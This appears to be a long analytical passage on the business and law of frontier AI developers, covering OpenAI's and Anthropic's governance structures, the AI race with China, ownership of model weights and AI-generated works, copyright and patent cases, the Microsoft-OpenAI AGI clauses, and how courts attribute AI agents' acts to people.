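OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, while DeepMind's total expenses that year were about $440 million. The founders' emails from the period show that they expected to need billions of dollars a year and disagreed about who would be in charge. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be majority owner and chief executive. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, objected that his terms could give him absolute control over human-level AI. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the founders considered many ways of raising money, including a cryptocurrency.

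Some of them also thought about getting rich. In a 2017 diary entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Altman, however, received no shares in the 2025 restructuring. The messages support at least three explanations for the change (a real shortage of money, a struggle for control, and personal gain), and all three could be true of the same people.

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in (Gadinis 2026), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Such a cap still leaves a strong profit motive. For an investor who sees a 2 per cent chance of a thousandfold gain and otherwise expects to lose everything, the cap reduces the expected return from 20 times the investment to twice the investment, which may still be worth the risk.

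The nonprofit's directors kept control of the subsidiary, and in November 2023 they used that control to fire Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors reinstated him. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had a great deal of money to lose, though they may also have liked Altman.

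Investors then demanded a more ordinary company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation that October and removed the cap. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, describes the result as the best OpenAI could have done given its constraints (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

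Musk sued over this history in 2024. He had given OpenAI $38 million and accused its leaders of "stealing a charity". OpenAI replied that it had not promised to remain a nonprofit in return for his donations, and that he himself had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google. On 18 May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict concerned only timing, it is no evidence about whether OpenAI changed out of necessity or greed. The emails are better evidence, though both sides chose the ones that helped them.

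### Who can overrule profit

Investors got most of what they wanted from OpenAI, but not control of the board. The OpenAI Foundation, the successor to the original nonprofit, appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety grounds. But Gioino reports that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves. Fried adds that Altman chose the current board.

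Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to consider the people the company affects as well as its shareholders, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders.

It therefore created the Trust, a group of independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust owns one special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, so it has to act through the directors it elects.

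Another special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic warned investors that its arrangements could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

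Critics say this protects the founders more than the public. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* calls the founders' control "impregnable" by design and says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had stopped caring about safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the board's nominating committee, which stock exchange rules normally reserve for independent directors.

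The founders also have a strong financial motive. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, worth $31 billion at $126 each. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave him about $6 billion. Because they are free from shareholders, the founders can put safety before profit, but they can also put their own wishes before both.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that people with this kind of power may do too much. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the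 directors wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors failed in the same way in 2023, since Altman returned and most of them left.

They also explain why Anthropic's Trust might do too little. When they wrote, in May 2026, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could dismiss it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the same concern earlier. Both pieces predate the prospectus that gave the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes, so investors may have less power over the Trust now.

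A dispute in February 2026 tested whether these structures affect what companies do. The Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on how the government could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a 27 August court ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation. OpenAI didn't visibly resist the government's demands, although it had the more elaborate structure. In an abstract of *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* published by LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt concludes that the companies responded differently because of their leaders' convictions. That seems right, though Anthropic may also have gained some customers and staff by refusing.

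### Governments and the race with China

The US government buys too little from AI companies to explain why they build these systems. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together they are worth less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Subsidies are larger, but they mostly go to chip factories. A 2022 US law provided about $39 billion for these factories, and China's third national chip fund has about $47 billion.

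Export controls affect developers more directly. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions reduce Nvidia's sales but protect American developers from Chinese rivals that would otherwise have more computing power. An American developer motivated only by profit would welcome them, and they probably increase the share of AI's value that American developers keep.

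Political talk can matter more than money because it affects which rules companies face. In 2024 a commission advised the US Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the US government's 2025 AI action plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. OpenAI cited the race with China when it argued against copyright rules that would slow it down.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that such talk helps to create the race. People who favour racing assume that AGI is possible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. They then treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs to one country such as these:

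| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs leave out the dangers of racing to the winner, such as war or loss of control. Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff of 4 to 2.5. The country should then do whatever it expects the rival to do. With these numbers, racing becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival will race is above 20 per cent. Speeches that raised the country's estimate of that chance from 10 to 30 per cent could therefore start a race that neither country wanted.

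The same example also supports a reply. If a 20 per cent chance is enough to justify racing, a government needs to be very confident in its rival before it holds back, and gentler speeches won't provide that confidence. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its developers sell competing models. American companies would also still race each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose influencing the rival through cooperation and deterrence, which would do more than a change of tone. Their argument is strongest against people who treat the race as unavoidable.

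Fear of a foreign rival can lead a government to fund AI that customers won't pay for. In the 1980s the US government spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. According to the AI Now Institute, everyone now agrees that the programme failed.

### Selling the promise

The institute also argues that companies promise human-level AI to attract money. The promise justifies enormous spending on data centres, and it makes the technology seem inevitable, which discourages governments from interfering. The institute believes warnings that AI could end humanity have a similar effect, because they make the systems sound powerful.

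The best example may be Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He said the company would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. Within a year, investors valued it at about $30 billion on the basis of that promise and Sutskever's reputation.

If the promise of human-level AI is profitable by itself, a company could make money from it without building anything, so investment doesn't prove that anyone expects to succeed. This argument works less well for the early years, since DeepMind's founders talked about human-level AI in 2010, when it put many investors off. It is also hard to explain why a company selling only a promise would spend as much on research as Anthropic does, though some research is necessary to keep the promise believable.

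### Valuable technologies that companies left alone

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes that companies always build what is profitable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value. Matthijs Maas adds in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that such restraint is easy to overlook because people remember the technologies that were built. The first four rows below come from fields on Grace's list.

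| Technology | Why people held back | How far AI is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified wheat, which Monsanto shelved in 2004 | Farmers feared losing foreign customers | Few buyers of AI have shown such reluctance |
| Some genetic engineering experiments, which scientists paused in 1974 | A small group agreed on the danger | A few companies lead, but they have revenue to lose |
| Human cloning | Legal bans, public disgust and a small market | The market for AI is enormous |
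| Nuclear power in the United States | High costs, regulation and fear of accidents | Data centres are also expensive and hard to hide |
| Identifying strangers from a photograph | Google and Facebook feared the public reaction | Very similar, and a start-up sold it anyway |

In most of these cases, law or public opinion had made the technology less profitable. Monsanto behaved as a company interested only in profit would, because farmers had little use for wheat they couldn't export. The cases are therefore good evidence that governments and customers can change what is profitable, but much weaker evidence that companies will give up a profit.

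Google and Facebook gave up, or at least postponed, a possible profit on face search, and the start-up Clearview AI then built a search engine from billions of photographs it had collected online. If a frontier developer held back, a start-up would find it much harder to take its place, because training a leading model costs billions. Other large developers could take its place more easily.

### Starting the work and continuing it

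Without OpenAI, Google might have kept its chatbot from the public for longer. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company had a capable chatbot by 2021. It held the chatbot back partly out of fear for its reputation, and it also had a very profitable search business to protect. It released a rival to ChatGPT only after ChatGPT appeared. An Associated Press article in Boston 25 News describes Google's Gemini as a response to the threat from ChatGPT.

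An industry motivated only by profit would probably have developed general language models eventually, since better search, translation and programming tools were worth paying for. It would have had less reason to aim openly at human-level AI in 2010 or 2015, and might have started years later. Nobody can say how many years later, because Google was already funding DeepMind and might have changed course for some other reason.

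The case for continuing depends less on the founders' ideals. If profit-only managers took over Anthropic tomorrow, they would inherit about $80 billion of annualised revenue, computing contracts they couldn't cancel and rivals only months behind. They would keep improving the models, and they would keep automating the company's research for as long as that gave them an advantage over rivals. They might drop some of the restrictions that the Pentagon disliked, and they would be less likely to delay a training run unless an incident forced them to. In 2023, OpenAI's directors found it hard to act against people who stood to gain from continuing.

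## Establishing who owns the system and what it makes

Managers who took over a frontier developer to run it purely for profit would need to know what they owned. The law protects some of a developer's assets much better than others. The AI system owns none of them, because it isn't a legal person.

| Asset | Usual owner | Main protection | How secure the title is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Often a cloud company | Ordinary property law | Very secure |
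| Code written by people | Their employer | Copyright and trade secrecy | Secure |
| Model weights | The developer | Trade secrecy | Secure until they leak |
| Text and images made by the system | The customer, if anyone | Copyright in any human part | Weak |
| An invention with a human inventor | Usually the inventor's employer | Patent | Fairly secure |
| An invention with no human inventor | Possibly nobody | Secrecy | Lasts as long as the secret |

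### Hardware and code

Whoever buys a chip owns it under ordinary property law. Frontier developers rent most of their chips, so their enormous computing contracts let them use the hardware but give them no claim to it after the contracts end. If a developer went bankrupt, the cloud company would keep the data centre and could rent it to a rival.

Employers normally own the copyright in code their employees write. But AI agents now write much of the developers' code, and copyright may not cover the parts that no person wrote. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code and sent copyright notices to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to have copies removed. Anyone contesting a notice could have argued that copyright didn't cover much of the code because Claude wrote it.

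### Why copyright may not protect model weights

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. To train a model, engineers choose the data and the design, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. Because nobody chooses the individual weights, Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the weights may fall outside copyright. They see the same problem when a developer trains a model to express particular views, because the developer only picks examples and lets the algorithm change the weights until the answers look right.

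The weights also have a practical function. US copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", in whatever form it appears, and courts have refused to protect purely functional parts of software.

The best reply compares weights to compiled software. A programmer writes readable code, a compiler turns it into numbers that nobody chose individually, and copyright still covers the result. Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison. Compiled software is a translation of something a person wrote, and a file of weights isn't. A developer might do better to cite photographers, who own their pictures even though the camera records every detail. But a photographer can usually foresee the picture far more precisely than an engineer can foresee the weights.

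*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights might instead qualify for the EU's database right, which protects investment in a collection of data and requires no author. That looks doubtful too. The right covers collections whose items make sense separately, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's highest court also decided in 2004 that money spent creating data, rather than collecting existing data, doesn't count as the necessary investment. Even if weights qualified, the right is available only to people and companies based in the EU.

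### Trade secrecy and how it ends

Trade secrecy suits weights much better. Under US law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret needs no human author and can last forever. The law forbids theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but a rival may discover the secret independently or work it out from a product obtained honestly.

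Trade secret protection ends when the secret becomes public, even if a thief published it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating. A developer can sue the person who leaked the weights, though few employees could pay for the loss. It can also sue a company that knowingly uses stolen weights, so large American companies would probably avoid them.

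A developer that releases a model's weights openly chooses to give up their secrecy. It may still attach conditions, as Meta did by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, those conditions are enforceable only as a contract, and someone who gets a copy from a friend may never have agreed to it.

Courts punish theft of AI secrets when the evidence is clear. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. Developers have a harder time winning against a rival that hires their staff. xAI sued OpenAI after several of its engineers moved there, and in February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because xAI hadn't adequately alleged that OpenAI itself took or used the secrets.

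A leak of model weights might cost a developer less than the price of training suggests. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from models less than six months old, so if its newest weights leaked, it could lose much of the income from that generation and still earn money from the next. The methods for training the next model could be a more valuable secret, and an engineer who changes jobs can remember them far more easily than a file of weights.

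### Whether contracts stop rivals from training on outputs

A rival can learn from a model's answers without seeing its weights, so developers' terms of use generally forbid customers to train competing models on those answers. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce these terms. When they wrote, no developer had tried to enforce the terms beyond suspending accounts.

US copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its text and later found the same pattern in Google's search results. Its terms forbade copying, but in 2022 a federal appeals court rejected its contract claim as an attempt to enforce a copyright it didn't own. An AI developer that sued under its terms over copied answers that nobody owns would be in much the same position.

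Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a different appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, even though it assumed the listings were not copyrighted. A developer's chances may therefore depend on where it sues. The contract also binds only the customer who agreed to it, so a rival that finds a collection of Claude's answers online has not breached any contract with Anthropic.

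Trade-secret law might help where contract law fails. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that this could be theft of a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote. The argument fits AI quite well, since a single answer from a model reveals little, but millions of answers can transfer a skill to another model.

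Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That seems closer to what the insurance bot did than to ordinary use. But an American judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, so blocking the accounts probably helps Anthropic more than suing would.

### Claims by the owners of the training data

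Authors, artists and publishers may also have claims against a developer for copying their work to train a model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over the use of their books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company had stored more than 7 million pirated books.

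Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of the roughly 480,000 books covered. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so a trial could have cost between $360 million and $72 billion. The settlement binds no other court and is far below the legal maximum, though Mills calls it a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The company could afford the settlement, as it took in $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

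Meta won a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days after the *Bartz* ruling, but on narrower grounds. The judge thought the most important question was whether a model's output would replace the authors' books in the market, and the authors hadn't offered evidence that it would. Better evidence could produce a different result, and he said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that he didn't consider whether the weights themselves were copies.

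In a third case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), the developer lost. The judge rejected the fair-use defence of Ross, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool, but noted that Ross's system wasn't generative AI. Ross appealed. All three are trial court rulings that other judges may decline to follow. They suggest that a developer is safest when it obtains its data lawfully and its model doesn't compete directly with the works it learned from.

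### Whether the model contains copies

If a model contains copies of copyrighted works, a developer could own the weights and still have no right to distribute them. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week on whether a model contains such copies.

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the UK. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy but found that Stable Diffusion wasn't one. She wrote that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory) because they are purely the product of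 patterns learned in training. Stability lost a smaller claim over trade marks in some of the generated images.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over German song lyrics that ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. The court decided that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model, and that it didn't matter how the memorisation worked. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception covered only assembling the training data, not memorisation in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

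The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Getty's case, the judge found that the model stored none of its pictures, while GEMA could show a model reproducing its lyrics. A model might contain copies only of the works it has memorised. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) supports this. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time, but far less of most other books.

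Neither ruling is likely to be final. A judge who saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software gave Getty permission to appeal, and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that OpenAI planned to appeal in Germany.

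Even if Getty wins, Stability may be able to keep serving UK users through its web version. Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that this version runs on servers abroad, so the weights enter the UK only when somebody downloads the model. A British ruling against the weights would therefore affect open-weight models most and give developers another reason to keep theirs closed. The Munich reasoning is a greater threat to closed models, because the court held OpenAI liable for the lyrics ChatGPT delivered to users as well as for those in the model. Developers can't easily remove a song from a trained model, so they would need to license it, filter the model's answers, or retrain the model without it.

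### Who owns what the system writes

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has spent years trying to get machines recognised as authors and inventors. He applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The court pointed out that copyright law assumes an author who can own property and has a nationality and a limited lifespan.

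On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says this ends the case for Thaler, "at least for now". The refusal isn't a ruling on the question, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question later.

Thaler had deliberately claimed no human contribution, so his case left open how much is enough for copyright. In 2025 the Copyright Office took the position that prompts alone don't give a person sufficient control over the result, but that people can own what they add, select or arrange. If a system drafts a novel and an author rewrites half of it, the author would own the rewritten half. The British statute is more generous, giving 50 years of copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it,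 though the government has consulted on abolishing this.

Developers lose little from these rules, because they charge for the use of the system and don't need to own its answers. OpenAI's terms of use give customers all the company's rights in the output, "if any". Customers have more to worry about, because an advertising agency that generates a jingle with no human contribution can't stop a competitor from using it. Film studios and publishers, whose business is selling copyrights, therefore have a reason to keep people involved even after a system can do the whole job.

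### Inventions with no human inventor

Thaler also applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light that he said another of his systems, DABUS, had invented. South Africa granted one in 2021 without examining whether a machine could be an inventor. US courts ruled against him because patent law requires an inventor to be an "individual", which they took to mean a human. Germany's highest civil court also required a human inventor, but in 2024 it allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor and add that DABUS had generated the invention.

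The UK Supreme Court also considered whether owning DABUS made Thaler the owner of its inventions, the way a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. In 2023 it decided that this old rule applies only to physical things, so owning an AI system is not enough to own a patent on what it invents.

Guidance the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. This replaced 2024 guidance that required the person to have made a significant contribution, a test designed for joint inventors.

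A chemist who suspects that a certain ring of atoms will block an enzyme, and uses an AI system to work out the rest of the molecule, has a reasonable claim to be an inventor. Her claim is weak if she asks only for "a drug against this disease" and receives a finished structure. If the system also chose the disease, no person conceived the drug, so nobody can validly patent it, and anyone may make it once the company publishes the structure.

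Secrecy then looks attractive, because a trade secret needs no inventor. If a secret earns a fixed profit each year until it gets out, its value today is

value of the secret = yearly profit / (discount rate + hazard rate)

where the hazard rate is the yearly chance that somebody leaks or rediscovers it. Suppose the invention earns $100 million a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A patent that lasted 20 years would be worth $851 million. If the patent turns out to be invalid, the company earns nothing, because its application has told everyone how the invention works.

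| Yearly chance of losing the secret | Value of the secret | A patent is better if its chance of holding up is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $667m | 78% |
| 10% | $500m | 59% |
| 30% | $250m | 29% |

A patent on an invention with no human inventor would almost certainly fail if properly challenged, so secrecy is the better protection whenever it is possible. A company can keep a better way of training models secret for years, but it can't do this with a drug, because regulators need the drug's structure and any competent laboratory can analyse a pill. The drug's maker would have to rely on the period of protection that drug regulators grant regardless of who invented it, which in the United States is five years for a new chemical drug and twelve for a biological one.

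A company that wants to patent an AI system's invention will be tempted to name an employee as the inventor. The Patent Office generally accepts the name on the form. But a rival sued for infringement could demand the system's logs in court, and a patent that names the wrong inventor can be invalid. So companies will probably have people make real choices during the work, even when the system would be faster without them.

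Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's legal campaign, argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that patents on machine inventions would encourage people to build inventive machines and publish the results. The argument is stronger for drugs, which still need expensive trials, than for inventions that cost little once the system exists. Abbott himself points out that a patentable invention must not be obvious to a skilled person in the field, so if every skilled person uses a superhuman system, almost anything that system can invent may count as obvious. Even human inventors would then get fewer patents.

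Present law gives a developer interested only in profit more reason to use its best system privately. The developer can keep its discoveries secret and use them to build better models, whereas a customer who wants to sell a product that others can examine may pay less for inventions that anyone can copy.

### Contracts that name human-level AI

Developers also divide ownership by contract, and OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the division depend on human-level AI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract became public during Musk's lawsuit, and Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that it defined AGI in almost the same way as OpenAI's charter. The reported requirement of $100 billion in returns came from a 2023 agreement.

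According to the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems would count as AGI only if they could generate all the profits its earliest investors were entitled to. A system that matched people at most work but couldn't earn that much would not have qualified. According to The Decoder, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft seemed likely to keep its rights for years.

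But OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration based on a high-performing model. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. At OpenAI's late 2026 revenue of about $50 billion a year, that would be $10 billion a year before any cap, which would give OpenAI a strong incentive to find that a model had reached AGI.

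In October 2025 the two companies gave the decision to an expert panel and separated Microsoft's rights into parts, as Microsoft announced:

| Right | When it would end under the 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products, including those built after AGI | 2032 |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if sooner |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | When the panel verified AGI |
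| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |

The second row may have mattered most. The companies counted models built only for internal use or research among OpenAI's research methods. If OpenAI had built an automated researcher and never sold it, Microsoft could have lost access just when the system became most valuable. Microsoft did gain the right to pursue AGI by itself, but it had to stay within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel's verdict.

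In April 2026 the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, would become non-exclusive. OpenAI agreed to keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. These dates are much easier for a court to apply than a definition of AGI. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the panel or the research licence, so outsiders can't tell whether AGI still affects the rights to internal models.

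Another contract may still depend on what OpenAI's systems can do. GeekWire reports that Amazon, which agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, must buy its remaining shares within five business days if OpenAI reaches a milestone. The public filing doesn't define the milestone, so anyone valuing OpenAI's shares has to guess whether it is AGI, a revenue target or something else.

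## Attributing the system's acts to a person

Suppliers will accept orders from an AI agent only if somebody is legally bound by them. The system itself can't be bound, because it isn't a legal person and, as Solicitors Journal points out, can't be held liable. Courts therefore attribute its acts to a person or company, and the hard part is deciding which one.

### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

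Agency law lets one person make contracts for another. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, divides its definition of agency into four elements:

- the principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it;
- the agent acts on the principal's behalf;
- the principal has the right to control the agent;
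- the agent agrees, or simply does what the principal asked.

An AI purchasing assistant seems to meet most of the elements of agency. Even the control element requires little supervision, because a principal who never uses a right of control still has it. Chang, writing about hiring software, points out that employers who can't inspect a program's rules can still reconfigure it, audit its results, overrule it or cancel the contract.

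Both parties to an agency relationship must be persons. According to the commentary to the Restatement of Agency, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and is only an instrument of whoever uses it.

If a human purchasing manager signs a contract without authority and the contract doesn't bind her employer, the supplier can usually claim its losses from her. A supplier that deals with an AI agent has no equivalent person to sue.

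### The system as its user's tool

The simplest solution is to treat the system like a vending machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court decided that a driver had made a contract with a car park's operator through its automatic ticket machine. The court did not need to consider what the machine intended.

American legislatures extended this idea to software. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Despite the name, an electronic agent isn't a legal agent. The official commentary describes it as a tool and makes the person who uses it responsible for the results.

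Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed to the contract, but it doesn't settle whose program it was or whether a mistake makes the contract unenforceable. Another section lets individuals cancel some contracts if they make a mistake while dealing with a machine that gave them no chance to correct it. That helps a customer who types 100 instead of 10, but not a business whose own software orders too much.

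The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset rules. Their commentary leaves courts free to reconsider if programs become able to act autonomously.

UNCITRAL, a United Nations commission, dealt with surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The parties to a contract can agree in advance whom to attribute the system's acts to. Otherwise, the acts are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. However, the other party can't rely on an act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The model law has no force in a country until that country adopts it.

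### Apparent authority

With human agents, the law distinguishes between what the principal told the agent and what the principal led others to believe. A company that introduces someone as its purchasing manager is bound by the ordinary purchasing contracts she signs, even if it secretly limited her spending. She has apparent authority as long as a supplier reasonably believes she may sign and that belief comes from something the company said or did.

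Courts would have to extend apparent authority to software by analogy, and users might welcome it. The doctrine protects only suppliers who reasonably believe the agent had authority, whereas a strict version of the tool rule makes users answer for whatever the tool does. Under that strict rule, a business could be worse off when its software exceeded a limit than when a careless clerk did.

### What courts have decided

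The best-known case about contracts made entirely by software is *Quoine v. B2C2*. In April 2017, a fault cut off outside price data to Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Software belonging to B2C2, a trading company, then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

A party can escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. In 2020, most of the judges in Singapore's highest court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He didn't know of any mistake, so the trades stood. According to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the minority would have asked instead whether a commercially reasonable person would regard the result as a mistake.

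In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a careless statement, not a contract.

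In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied recruitment software, but not the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software. Every employer turned him down, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination under US laws that cover employers and "any agent" of an employer.

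Workday replied that it only sold software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue, because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), gives the example of a supplier that secretly designs its software to reject everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the supplier counted as their agent.

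The alleged agent is Workday, a legal person, not its software. Workday argues that part of the case depends on official guidance that no longer carries much weight, but Chang thinks the agency claim is safe because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent".

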